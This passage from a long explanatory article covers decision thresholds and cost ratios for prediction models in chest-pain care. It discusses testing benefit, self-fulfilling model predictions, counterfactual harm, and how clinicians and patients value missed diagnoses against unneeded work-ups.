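To estimate the benefit of testing, the researchers compared patients who arrived during different shifts. Some triage teams suspect heart attacks more readily than others, and patients don't choose their team. Across 3,951 shifts, after adjusting for predicted risk and time of arrival, the researchers found that more testing made no detectable difference to deaths on average. Among patients in the top fifth of predicted risk, however, mortality over the next year was about 2.5 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest-testing ones, a reduction of roughly a third.

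This is the closest thing to causal evidence in the study, but the effect looks too large. In the quarter of shifts with the most testing, 32.3% of these patients were tested, compared with 5.8% in the quarter with the least. If that gap produced the whole fall in mortality, about one life was saved for every 11 extra tests. In their cost calculations, the researchers assume that a fifth of heart attacks are fatal and that treatment averts a quarter of the loss, which comes to one life saved for every 20 blockages treated. Part of the difference may come from drugs such as aspirin, which undiagnosed patients also go without. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error nearly half its size.

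Staff who test more may also be more careful in other ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that careful staff should help low-risk patients too, and that they found no such benefit. But few low-risk patients die whatever the staff do, so a benefit in that group would be hard to detect. More testing probably helps high-risk patients, but by less than 2.5 points.

Doctors on low-testing shifts did not save money wisely either. They tested fewer of the lowest-risk patients (0.4% against 3.0%), but they cut tests for high-risk patients by almost the same proportion. In a conservative simulation of better testing choices, the number of tests fell by 47%, and 29% of the remaining tests went to patients whom doctors do not currently test.

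To choose patients by benefit, a developer has to estimate each patient's risk with treatment and without it, but no patient's record contains both outcomes. Comparing treated with untreated patients can mislead because doctors treat the people they have reason to worry about. Random assignment removes this difference between the groups, and a natural experiment can remove part of it.

### Predictions that change the outcomes they predict

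Once doctors act on a model, they change the outcomes that its developers would use to check it. A harmful model can then look better after deployment than before. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an example from cancer care.

A clinic gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the side effects are severe, it decides to reserve the treatment for patients who are likely to live longest. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the clinic stops treating them, even though fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy.

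The paper gives no figures for this case, so suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. Sixty of those with slow-growing tumours live for six months with or without radiotherapy. Forty of those with fast-growing tumours live that long with radiotherapy, and 20 without it. The model, trained on the old records, predicts six-month survival of 60% for patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% for those with fast-growing ones.

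| | Before the clinic used the model | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Log loss | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Both measures have improved even though twenty more patients have died. The clinic withheld treatment from the patients with the worse outlook, which made the two groups easier to tell apart.

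The model's calibration does get worse, since it predicts 40% survival for a group in which 20% survive. A clinic that noticed might retrain the model on the new data. The new model would predict 20% and be perfectly calibrated, and log loss would fall to 0.59, but the clinic would still be withholding a treatment that works. In a related result, Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated both before and after deployment has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

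A good model can look worse after deployment. Suppose 100 patients have a 20% risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 5% risk, and none of them get treatment. A hospital then uses the model to identify and treat the high-risk group, which halves that group's risk. Heart attacks fall from 25 to 15, but the AUC also falls, from 0.67 to 0.59, because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw the model.

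For chest pain, a falling AUC could also be a sign of harm. If a department used to work up everyone and now sends low-risk patients home, missed heart attacks will raise the rate of bad outcomes in the low-risk group, which again makes the groups more alike. To interpret the change, the hospital has to know whom it treated before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues set out the possible combinations, but only for a case simpler than real departments, in which the model has a single yes-or-no input and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one.

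The researchers therefore recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which would give randomly chosen groups of doctors access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is weaker, because other things in the hospital may have changed in the meantime.

### Harm compared with what would have happened

A trial of this kind compares average outcomes. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that averages leave out whether a treatment harms patients who would have done better without it, which doctors care about. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients, and two drugs for it. A gentle drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. A harsh drug cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug, 80% of patients survive, but the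 harsh drug kills some who would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically prefer the gentle one.

Their definition compares what happened with what would have happened to the same patient under a default action, such as no treatment:

$$h = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\; U(\text{default outcome}) - U(\text{actual outcome})\}\big]$$

$U$ is the value of an outcome to the patient, and the average is taken over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen. The maximum means that only losses count. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the gentle drug does no harm. The harsh drug does 0.10 of harm, because half of the patients would have survived untreated and it kills a fifth of those. Its benefit is also larger, 0.40 against the gentle drug's 0.30, so both drugs have a net gain of 0.30. To make a decision system avoid harm, Richens and colleagues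 subtract $\lambda h$ from the value of each outcome, where $\lambda$ sets how much extra weight harm gets.

Their main theorem concerns objectives that developers can calculate from the patient's characteristics, the action and the actual outcome. Ordinary machine learning uses objectives of this kind, and expected harm, which weights the harm of each result by its probability, is one of them. If there are at least two alternatives to the default, and outcomes matter enough to the patient, then for any such objective there is some change in how treatments work after which optimizing it leads to a needlessly harmful action, even if the model is retrained on new data. An action is needlessly harmful if another would do at least as well on average with less counterfactual harm.

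In the two-drug example, a developer could add a penalty for deaths after the harsh drug, and the system would choose the gentle one. Now suppose the drugs swap effects, so that the gentle one kills 20% of patients and the harsh one kills nobody. Survival is still 80% for both, so the data look the same as before, and the penalty still makes the system choose the gentle drug, even though it is now the one that kills patients.

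The theorem proves that such changes exist, but not that they are common. Richens and colleagues examined a more practical case using trial data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day. A somewhat lower dose reduced counterfactual harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%, though the harm figure depends on the statistical model they assumed for how individual patients respond.

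That dependence is the most serious problem with the definition, because nobody can observe whether a patient who died on a drug would have lived without it. A trial of either drug would show 50% survival without treatment and 80% with it. Those results are compatible with the drug killing none of the patients who would otherwise have lived, or killing as many as 20% of all patients. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, propose calling a treatment harmful if patients with the same relevant characteristics do worse on it on average, which a trial can establish. They argue this is closer to medical ethics in practice, where a doctor who gives an accepted treatment has met the standard of care even if some patients would have done better without it.

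Mueller and Pearl argue that only counterfactual reasoning can detect certain harmful treatments. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) replies that their example gives the counterfactual analysis extra non-experimental data. When both approaches use the same information, they identify the same treatments as harmful.

Giving harm extra weight can also lead to more deaths. Suppose an improved version of the harsh drug cures 86% of patients and kills 14%. Its counterfactual harm is 0.07, so with $\lambda = 1$ it scores 0.79, while the gentle drug scores 0.80. The system would choose the gentle drug, and six more patients in every 100 would die. Richens and colleagues accept trades of this kind as part of being averse to harm, but a patient who mainly wants to survive might not.

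Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, found another problem in a simpler version of the definition that counts the patients a treatment makes worse off but ignores how much worse off they are. In their invented tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics are at least as good as no treatment by this count, and weak antibiotics are at least as good as strong ones. Yet at least two thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A clinic that switched treatments one comparison at a time could therefore end up with a worse treatment than it started with. The version by Richens and colleagues avoids this circularity as long as the default stays the same, because it gives each treatment a single score.

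The choice of default is awkward for chest pain, however. If the default is to send the woman of 55 home, a missed heart attack counts as a benefit she did not get, and a stroke during catheterisation counts as harm. If the default is the full work-up, sending her home with a heart attack counts as harm. With a large $\lambda$, the choice of default could decide whether she gets the work-up. A hospital that weighs both errors by their expected harm does not need a default, and it can use a trial to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

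## Turning the costs of errors into a decision threshold

Once a hospital has estimated how much harm each error does, a short calculation gives the predicted risk above which a work-up is the better choice. It starts from the harm of all four possible results. Suppose they are these, in units of one unneeded work-up:

| | Patient has ACS | Patient does not have ACS |
|---|---|---|
| Work-up | 21 | 1 |
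| Home | 70 | 0 |

Even with prompt treatment, a patient with ACS suffers some harm, here 20 units, plus 1 from the work-up. The cost of an error is the extra harm compared with the correct decision for the same patient. A false negative therefore costs 70 − 21 = 49 units, and a false positive costs 1 − 0 = 1. Call these costs $C_{FN}$ and $C_{FP}$. If a patient's risk is $p$, sending them home costs $p\,C_{FN}$ on average, and the work-up costs $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. The work-up is better if

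$$p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

Here the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so it is 50% if both errors are equally bad. The formula also gives the thresholds used earlier to compare Models A and B, such as 10% for a cost ratio of 9, 2% for 49 and 1% for 99.

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this rule to medicine in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's formula as $1/(1+B/H)$, where $B$ is what a patient with the disease gains from treatment and $H$ is what a patient without it loses. The two formulas are the same because $B$ is the cost of a false negative and $H$ is the cost of a false positive.

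Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the threshold for machine learning, where standard methods in effect used 50%. Elkan recommended training a model on the data as they are, then applying the costs to its probabilities. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, give an example in which missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A doctor should then act on any risk above 1%, even though nearly all patients just above that threshold don't have pneumonia.

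### Cost tables with mixed baselines

Elkan warns that it is easy to write a cost table whose entries don't share a baseline. In a table published with a set of German loan data, the cost to the bank is 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for a correct decision. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the customer is, so the two entries for refusal, 1 and 0, should be equal.

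Suppose the bank lends to one good customer and one bad one, and refuses one of each. It gains 1 and loses 5, a net loss of 4. If it lends to four good customers instead, it gains 4. The two results differ by 8, but the table gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of 6.

The bank would still make the right decisions with this table. Ling and Sheng (2008) show in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that adding a constant to both entries for one kind of case never changes the best decision, because the rule uses only the difference between them. With either version of the table, the bank should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above one in six. But the totals are misleading for comparing groups with different proportions of good and bad customers. In medicine, costs measured against the correct decision likewise add up to the avoidable harm in a hospital, which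 is less than the total harm its patients suffer.

An inconsistency between the two entries for the same kind of patient is more serious. Suppose a hospital enters all 70 units of harm for a missed case of ACS but 0 for a case that doctors find and treat. It then attributes to the decision 21 units of harm that the patient would have suffered anyway. The cost ratio rises to 70, and the threshold falls from 2% to 1.4%.

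Elkan also requires that an error always cost more than the correct decision. The formula therefore doesn't apply to patients too frail to benefit from a work-up even if they have ACS.

### Deciding whether to test

So far the work-up has been a single step, but doctors often order a test first and go on to catheterisation only if the result is positive. The test has its own risks and is sometimes wrong. For this case, Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower one, and should treat without testing above the upper one.

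Let $Se$ and $Sp$ be the test's sensitivity and specificity, and $t$ the harm it does to everyone who has it. The lower threshold is Mullainathan and Obermeyer's rule for when to test, rewritten with costs measured against the correct decision. The upper one comes from comparing the test with immediate treatment. Testing saves $(1-p)\,Sp\,C_{FP}$ in needless treatment, and it costs $p\,(1-Se)\,C_{FN}$ in missed cases plus $t$. At the upper threshold, the saving equals the cost. The two thresholds, which Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, write in an equivalent form, are

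$$p_{\text{test}}=\frac{(1-Sp)\,C_{FP}+t}{(1-Sp)\,C_{FP}+Se\,C_{FN}} \qquad p_{\text{treat}}=\frac{Sp\,C_{FP}-t}{Sp\,C_{FP}+(1-Se)\,C_{FN}}$$

Suppose the woman of 55 with chest pain can go home, go straight to catheterisation or have a CT scan of her coronary arteries first. A needless catheterisation costs 1 unit, a missed ACS costs 49, and the scan costs 0.1. For CT, Böttcher and Felder use a sensitivity of 93.7% and a specificity of 84.7%, which come from patients with stable coronary disease and may not hold in an emergency department. The thresholds are then

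$$p_{\text{test}}=\frac{0.153+0.1}{0.153+45.9}=0.55\% \qquad p_{\text{treat}}=\frac{0.847-0.1}{0.847+3.09}=19\%$$

If her risk is 5%, she should have the scan. If no scan is available, she should go to catheterisation, because 5% is above the simple threshold of 2%.

A less accurate test is worth doing for fewer people. An exercise test has a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 77% in the same source. If it also does 0.1 units of harm, it is worth doing only for risks between 1.0% and 4.1%. For the woman with a 5% risk, a normal result would still leave a risk of 2.1%, so a doctor following the rule would send her to catheterisation whatever the test found. The range of risks that justify a test also narrows as the test becomes more harmful. If the CT scan did more than 0.77 units of harm, nobody should have it.

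Some guidelines contain a cost ratio that nobody chose. In 2013 the European Society of Cardiology advised against testing for stable coronary disease when its probability was below 15% or above 85%. The reasoning was that the tests were right about 85% of the time, so outside that range they would cause more wrong diagnoses than they prevented. Böttcher and Felder point out that this treats the two errors as equally costly and the test as free and harmless. With a cost ratio of 49, the same test would be worth doing between 0.4% and 10%. (A missed case of stable disease is usually less dangerous than a missed heart attack, so 49 is probably too high there.)

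Doctors don't agree on the thresholds either. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, gave 200 American and Swiss clinicians short case descriptions, randomly varying the stated probability of disease. For ACS, the Americans began testing at 3.8% and the Swiss at 0.7%, although that difference could be due to chance. The Americans stopped testing and accepted the diagnosis at 76%, and the Swiss at 58%. Both upper thresholds are much higher than the 19% in the worked example, which would make sense if the clinicians considered further tests accurate and nearly harmless.

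### A test threshold of 2% for ACS

In *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching*, Kline, Johnson and colleagues (2005) used Pauker and Kassirer's method to calculate a test threshold of 2.0% for acute coronary syndrome (ACS). This implies that leaving one patient with ACS untested is as bad as testing 49 patients without it, once the errors and risks of testing are included.

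To use such a threshold, a doctor needs a good estimate of risk before the test. The researchers' program took eight facts about a patient, such as age group, sweating and certain ECG changes, and looked for exact matches among 14,796 earlier emergency patients. It then estimated the patient's risk as the share of matches who had ACS. For a 41-year-old Black woman with no sweating, no history of coronary disease, no chest tenderness and none of those ECG changes, it found 439 matches. Four had ACS, so her estimated risk was 0.9%.

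They tested the program on 7,059 other patients, 8.5% of whom had ACS within 30 days, and compared it with an older logistic regression equation:

| | Patients below 2% | ACS within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute matching | 1,670 | 28 (1.7%) |
| Older equation | 244 | 4 (1.6%) |

The matching program picked out almost seven times as many patients who might do without testing, at a similar rate of ACS. But that rate, 1.7%, is close to the 2% threshold. If doctors had sent all 1,670 patients home untested, they would have spared 1,642 people a needless test and missed 28 cases, each counted as 49 units, for a net saving of 270 units. At the upper end of the confidence interval, 2.4%, they would have missed about 40 cases, for a net loss of about 330 units. A group that averages 1.7% also probably includes some patients whose own risk is above 2%.

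Adding one troponin test improves the result. Among patients with an estimate below 2% and a normal first troponin, 16 of 1,605 (1.0%) had ACS, and the net saving would be about 800 units. However, nobody in this study went home early because of the program. Kline and Johnson also worked part-time for the company that sold the software.

Kline then tested whether showing patients and doctors the estimated risk of ACS changes what they do. In *Randomized trial of computerized quantitative pretest probability in low-risk chest pain patients* (Kline, Zeitouni and colleagues, 2009), half the patients and their doctors received a printout of that estimate. The trial took place at a single hospital in Charlotte, North Carolina, according to a review by Washington University in St. Louis (2018).

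| | No printout (185 patients) | Printout (184 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed or missed ACS | 1 patient | 0 patients |
| Chest imaging with substantial radiation and a negative result | 20% | 9% |
| Admission without a significant heart or vessel diagnosis | 11% | 5% |
| Return to hospital and readmission within 7 days | 11% | 4% |
| Very satisfied with the doctor's explanation | 38% | 49% |

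The reduction in imaging is fairly convincing, but the difference in admissions could be due to chance. One missed case in the whole trial is too few to tell whether the printout was safe. It's also unclear why it worked. The doctors' average risk estimate before seeing it was 4%, the same as the computer's. The printout may have corrected individual estimates, or it may have given doctors a justification for not ordering a test. Kline's 2005 team considered fear of lawsuits a major reason for testing low-risk patients.

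A larger trial at four hospitals found a smaller effect. In *Multicenter, randomized trial of quantitative pretest probability to reduce unnecessary medical radiation* (2014), 541 patients with chest pain and breathlessness completed the study, and the doctors in one group received estimated risks along with suggested actions. The share of patients who had substantial chest radiation but no serious heart or lung diagnosis fell from 33% to 25%. The trial can't separate the effect of the risk estimates from that of the suggested actions.

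NEJM Journal Watch describes a related study of 840 patients, in which the software estimated that the risks of ACS and of a clot in the lung were both below 2.5% for 27% of patients. None of these patients had either diagnosis within 90 days. That is reassuring, but in a group of about 227 patients, a true rate of 1% would produce no cases about one time in ten.

Some evidence also suggests that testing low-risk patients does little for them. Reinhardt, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Noninvasive Cardiac Testing vs Clinical Evaluation Alone in Acute Chest Pain*, found that patients who had no cardiac stress test or scan left sooner, received less radiation and had lower costs, with no difference in missed acute coronary syndrome. The researchers reanalysed a trial that had randomised patients for a different comparison, so the untested patients may have been healthier to begin with.

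### Costs that differ between patients

A single threshold for everyone assumes that each error does every patient the same harm. Besides frailty, which reduces the benefit of a stent, weak kidneys or a tendency to bleed can raise a patient's threshold by making catheterisation riskier. Here are three invented cases:

| Patient | Cost of an unneeded work-up | Cost of a missed ACS | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
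| Woman of 55, otherwise healthy | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Woman of 55 with kidney disease | 3 | 49 | 5.8% |
| Frail man of 85 who bleeds easily | 4 | 20 | 17% |

If all three have a 5% risk of ACS, only the first should get the work-up. Older patients tend to have a higher risk as well as a higher threshold, so age alone doesn't determine whether their risk exceeds the threshold.

Elkan makes the same point with an example about card payments, in which approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole amount, while refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 and the 2% fee it would have earned. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank. The bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above 2%.

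The threshold for treatment depends on a patient's preferences as well as their medical risks. Djulbegovic and colleagues calculate when a patient who has had a blood clot should keep taking the blood thinner rivaroxaban. In a trial, the drug reduced new clots by 81%, from 7.1% of patients to 1.3%, but caused bleeding in 4.8%. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking when the risk of a new clot is above 0.048/0.812, or 5.9%. Most patients consider a bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. For patients who would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, the threshold is 0.3%. If a patient were twice as likely to bleed from the drug and considered a bleed as bad as a clot, the threshold would be 11.8%, which is higher than the 7.1% average risk of a new clot without the drug in the trial.

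One way to use a patient's own threshold is to tell them their risk and let them help decide. *Shared decision making in patients with low risk chest pain* (Hess, Hollander and colleagues, 2016) compared this with usual care. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Chest Pain Choice* (2016), 37% of the patients who shared the decision went to an observation unit for cardiac testing, compared with 52% of those who received usual care. Perhaps many of the patients who shared the decision had a higher threshold than their doctors, or hadn't known how low their risk was. The trial was too small to compare rates of heart attack.

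### How the rule can fail

The correct threshold can still lead to wrong decisions if the predicted risks are wrong. Suppose 3,000 patients form three equal groups, with true ACS risks of 0.5%, 4% and 20%. The cost ratio is 49, so the threshold is 2%. One model is calibrated, another underestimates every patient's odds by a factor of three, and another overestimates them by a factor of five.

| Model | Predicted risks | Groups that go home | Total harm |
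|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.5%, 4%, 20% | Lowest-risk group | 2,005 |
| Odds too low | 0.2%, 1.4%, 7.7% | Lowest and middle groups | 3,005 |
| Odds too high | 2.5%, 17%, 56% | None | 2,755 |

All three models have the same AUC. The hospital works up every patient if it uses the model that predicts too high, as it would with no model. The model that predicts too low is worse than no model, because using it leads the hospital to send home 40 patients with ACS from the middle group.

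If a model's predictions are wrong by the same factor for everyone, moving the cutoff can restore the decisions of the calibrated model. The cutoff would be 0.7% for the model that predicts too low and 9% for the one that predicts too high. Ling and Sheng describe a method that searches past cases for the cutoff with the lowest cost. It requires the model to rank cases correctly, but the probabilities don't have to be correct. The model may be off by a different factor at another hospital, so the cutoff would need adjusting again.

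Both methods in Kline's 2005 study had calibration problems. The older equation gave 3,813 patients a risk between 10% and 30%, but only 7.1% of them had ACS, which helps explain why it put so few people below 2%. The matching program made the more dangerous error of underestimating risk in patients with ST elevation on the ECG, a group of 713 whom the researchers had left out of the main comparison. It put 78 of them below 2%, but four of those (5.1%) had ACS. A single new cutoff can't correct errors that differ between groups of patients.

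The costs also have to match the outcome the model predicts. Suppose that one in ten patients with a missed ACS has a fatal or disabling heart attack that treatment would have prevented, and that such a heart attack is as bad as 490 unneeded work-ups. A missed ACS is then as bad as 49 unneeded work-ups on average, and a model that predicts ACS needs a threshold of 2%. A model that predicts the preventable heart attack itself should use 490, which gives a threshold of 0.2%. A developer who used 49 for that model would count the one-in-ten chance twice and set the threshold too high, so the hospital would send home patients who need treatment. In the blood thinner example, Djulbegovic and colleagues show that this kind of double counting raises the threshold from 5.9% to 83%.

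The rule also assumes that harms add up, so that a 1% chance of death counts one hundredth as much as a certain death. Doctors and patients often don't reason like this. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite studies in which models based on regret fit doctors' decisions better. A doctor who would find a missed heart attack unbearable may order a test even when the probability of one is well below the calculated threshold. Whether the rule should give way in such cases is a question about values, and a hospital that wants to give extra weight to regret can include it in the costs.

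Finally, the calculation treats each patient separately. One more unneeded admission does little harm on a quiet night, but when only one monitored bed is left, it may delay treatment for someone with a heart attack. This raises the cost of a false positive, and with it the threshold for the next patient.

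## Where the cost ratio comes from and who sets it

Patient data can supply only part of the cost ratio that the threshold formula needs. With enough records, researchers can estimate how often a missed ACS leads to a death that treatment would have prevented, and how often an unneeded work-up leads to a stroke. Somebody still has to judge how many strokes are as bad as one death, and whether a night in hospital or a bill for $5,000 should count too. A developer who ships a model with a fixed cutoff has made those judgements, perhaps without noticing, for every hospital that uses it.

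### Miss rates that doctors accept

One approach is to ask doctors what miss rate they would accept among the patients they send home. The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) addressed this in its 2018 policy on suspected acute coronary syndrome (ACS) without ST elevation. The policy counted major adverse cardiac events (MACE) within 30 days, meaning death from heart disease, a heart attack, or a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. *From Haystack to Needle* (Schnittke, 2026) quotes the committee's "assumption" that most patients and providers would accept a miss rate of 1% to 2%. ACEP, the American Heart Association and others issued a guideline on managing ACS in 2025, but ACEP's *Non–ST-Elevation Acute Coronary Syndromes* still lists the 2018 recommendations on whom to send home.

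Many doctors want a much lower rate. Shortly before the policy came out, Weinstock and colleagues asked 509 clinicians at an emergency medicine conference what risk of MACE they would accept when discharging a fit person aged 50 to 60. The last column of the table shows the cost ratio each answer would imply if it were used as a decision threshold.

| Acceptable risk | Share of clinicians | Implied cost ratio |
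|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 14% | 9,999 |
| 0.1% | 33% | 999 |
| 0.25% | 10% | 399 |
| 0.5% | 13% | 199 |
| 1% | 23% | 99 |
| 2% | 6% | 49 |
| 4% | under 1% | 24 |

The median answer was 0.25%, and 47% of the clinicians would accept no more than 0.1%. For comparison, about 0.4% of patients sent home from hospitals in Western Australia had ACS or died within 30 days. Nearly half of the clinicians therefore wanted a rate no more than a quarter of Western Australia's, though the two measures differ somewhat.

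The question came from *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event* (Than, Herbert and colleagues, 2013). Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues asked it in 2021 at the same conference as in 2018, and reported the answers in *What Is the Acceptable Miss Rate for a Major Adverse Cardiac Event* (2022). Half of respondents accepted a miss rate of only 0.01% to 0.1%, and 31% accepted 1% to 2%, results they describe as similar to those of both earlier surveys. The policy doesn't seem to have changed many people's views. But only 126 of 2,187 attendees answered, and fewer of them worked in the United States than in 2018.

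The answers may also depend on how researchers ask. According to *Non-ED Providers Have Surprisingly Low Risk Tolerance*, emergency staff would accept a 1% chance of a missed diagnosis in a family member for nearly all the dangerous conditions listed.

### Averages and thresholds

Converting a tolerated miss rate into a cost ratio is risky, because a miss rate is an average over everyone who goes home. A threshold concerns the last patient discharged, whose risk is higher than the average. Suppose a hospital has three groups of patients it might send home:

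| Group | Patients | Cases of ACS | Risk in this group | Miss rate if this group and those above it go home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Low risk | 500 | 5 | 1% | 0.4% |
| Moderate risk | 250 | 10 | 4% | 0.9% |

A hospital that tolerates a miss rate of 1% can discharge all three groups. But if it used a cost ratio of 99, which the table of survey answers gives for 1%, it would keep the moderate-risk group for a work-up. Discharging that group spares 240 people an unneeded work-up, which counts as one unit of harm each, but misses ten cases that count as 99 units each, so it adds 750 units of harm overall. Discharging the group makes sense only if the ratio is 24 or lower.

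The average also depends on who else comes in. If another 1,000 patients with almost no risk arrived and went home, the miss rate would fall to 0.6%, and the hospital could discharge some patients with a risk well above 4% without exceeding its limit.

The average risk in a low-risk group can look acceptable even when patients at its edge have a much higher risk. This can happen with the HEART score, which adds up points for a patient's history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin. The American College of Emergency Physicians considers a score of 3 or less low-risk, with a miss rate between 0% and 2%. *Elevated Major Adverse Cardiac Event (MACE) Risk* found that 4.4% of patients at one hospital with a score of exactly 3 had an event within 90 days, more than twice the 2% limit, while none of those with lower scores did.

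ACEP and the surveyed doctors may not have been talking about the same quantity. The survey described one patient, so its answers are probably closer to thresholds than to rates. The policy gives a rate, but the reasoning behind it concerns a threshold. According to ACEP Now's *How to Manage Suspected Non–ST-Elevation Acute Coronary Syndrome* (2018), the committee doubted that further testing does more good than harm once a patient's risk is down to 2%. If the committee is right, patients just below 2% should go home, and the average risk among everyone discharged should be well under 2%.

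The miss rate also depends on what counts as a miss. In *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score*, 2.2% of the patients whom doctors discharged had an event under a broad definition, which included planned procedures and narrowed arteries found on a later scan. A narrower definition, limited to deaths, heart attacks and emergency procedures, gave a rate of 0.5%. A doctor who tolerates a 1% miss rate would accept the hospital's record only under the narrower definition.

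In *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues (2018) asked 313 Dutch general practitioners (GPs) how many missed cases of acute coronary syndrome (ACS) and how many unneeded referrals they would accept. About 70% would accept missing ACS in 0.1% to 1% of patients without typical symptoms, and 75% set a limit of at most 50 unneeded referrals per case of ACS. Harskamp and colleagues think GPs can't meet both targets by clinical judgement alone, because a miss rate below 1% would require them to refer virtually everybody. But whether referring everybody would exceed the referral limit depends on how common ACS is. It would mean 19 unneeded referrals per case if 5% of patients have ACS, which is well within the limit, and 66 if 1.5% have it.

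Neither answer gives a cost ratio, because both are averages. To find one, the researchers would have to ask about a change at the margin. For example, *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score* reports that one version of a chest pain score would have led to 29 more referrals and three fewer missed events, or about nine unneeded referrals for each extra event found. A GP who would accept that trade has a cost ratio of at least nine.

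### Years of life and money

Health economists estimate the cost of each type of error and calculate the ratio from those estimates. Their usual unit is the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY). One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. The fractions come from asking people how they value different states of health, so this method includes value judgements too.

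As an invented example, suppose that missing ACS in the 55-year-old woman with chest pain would raise her risk of death by 3 percentage points and her risk of heart failure by 10. If death would mean a loss of 15 QALYs and heart failure a loss of 3, the expected loss from a missed diagnosis is 0.45 + 0.30, or 0.75 QALYs. If the complications of an unneeded work-up would lose her 0.015 QALYs on average, the ratio of the two losses is 50 and the threshold is about 2%.

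The work-up also costs money. If its price is $5,000 and society will pay $150,000 for a QALY (the usual American limit, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer used to judge cardiac tests), the bill is equivalent to 0.033 QALYs. The total harm of an unneeded work-up is then equivalent to 0.048 QALYs, so the ratio falls to 16 and the threshold rises to 6%. With a limit of $50,000, the threshold would be 13%. (This leaves out the cost of treating patients who do have ACS.) The threshold differs across the three versions only because of the price put on a QALY, since the medical facts are the same.

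This method lets people see which number they disagree about, but some of the numbers are poor. For example, the study by Pope and colleagues, described earlier, can't rule out that missed heart attack patients die at the same rate as those who are not missed. If missing ACS caused no extra deaths, the ratio in the example would be 20 instead of 50, before counting money. QALYs also give less weight to saving older people, because they have fewer years left to lose, and people disagree about whether that is fair.

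### What patients prefer

Patients bear most of the medical harm from both errors, so it seems natural to ask them. In *Measuring Patient Tolerance for Future Adverse Events* (2014), Chen, Cooper and colleagues asked lower-risk chest pain patients in an emergency department how high the risk of a bad outcome would have to be before they preferred admission. They analysed answers from 234 patients. The average answer was 1 in 233 when the researchers gave risks as percentages, and 1 in 2,425 when they gave them as frequencies, such as "1 in 1,000".

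Those answers, read as decision thresholds, give cost ratios of 232 and 2,424, so the wording alone changed the ratio tenfold. Patients' answers also stayed close to whichever risk they saw first, and 59% of patients chose the lowest or highest value on offer. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't seem to work. Patients and doctors both tend to overestimate the danger. Erik Hess, who has run trials of shared decisions about chest pain, said the real average risk of death or heart attack within 30 days was below 2% (Medical Xpress, 2015).

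Researchers on cancer screening have used a more careful method, the discrete choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between options with different benefits and harms. Boone, Mallett and colleagues offered 72 patients and 50 healthcare professionals a choice between two CT scans for bowel cancer (*Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, 2013). The more sensitive scan found one more cancer per 5,000 people but raised more false alarms, each leading to an unneeded colonoscopy. To find one more cancer, the median patient would accept 4,250 extra false alarms, the most the experiment offered, and the median professional would accept 1,250.

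Interviewers had told the patients that colonoscopy perforates the bowel in about one person in 500. At that rate, 4,250 colonoscopies would cause eight or nine perforations for each extra cancer found. Perhaps the patients did value finding a cancer that highly. Only 16 of the 47 participants who had accepted any number of false alarms named a limit after the researchers showed them extra slides about the harms.

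Another possible explanation is that patients were thinking in percentages, in which case the ratio partly reflects how rare the disease is. For polyps, which can turn into cancer, the median patient accepted 22 extra false alarms per case found. The ratio for cancer was nearly 200 times as high, but the falls in specificity that patients accepted were much closer, at 85 percentage points for cancer and 55 for polyps. Most of the gap between the ratios arises because polyps are 125 times as common as cancer.

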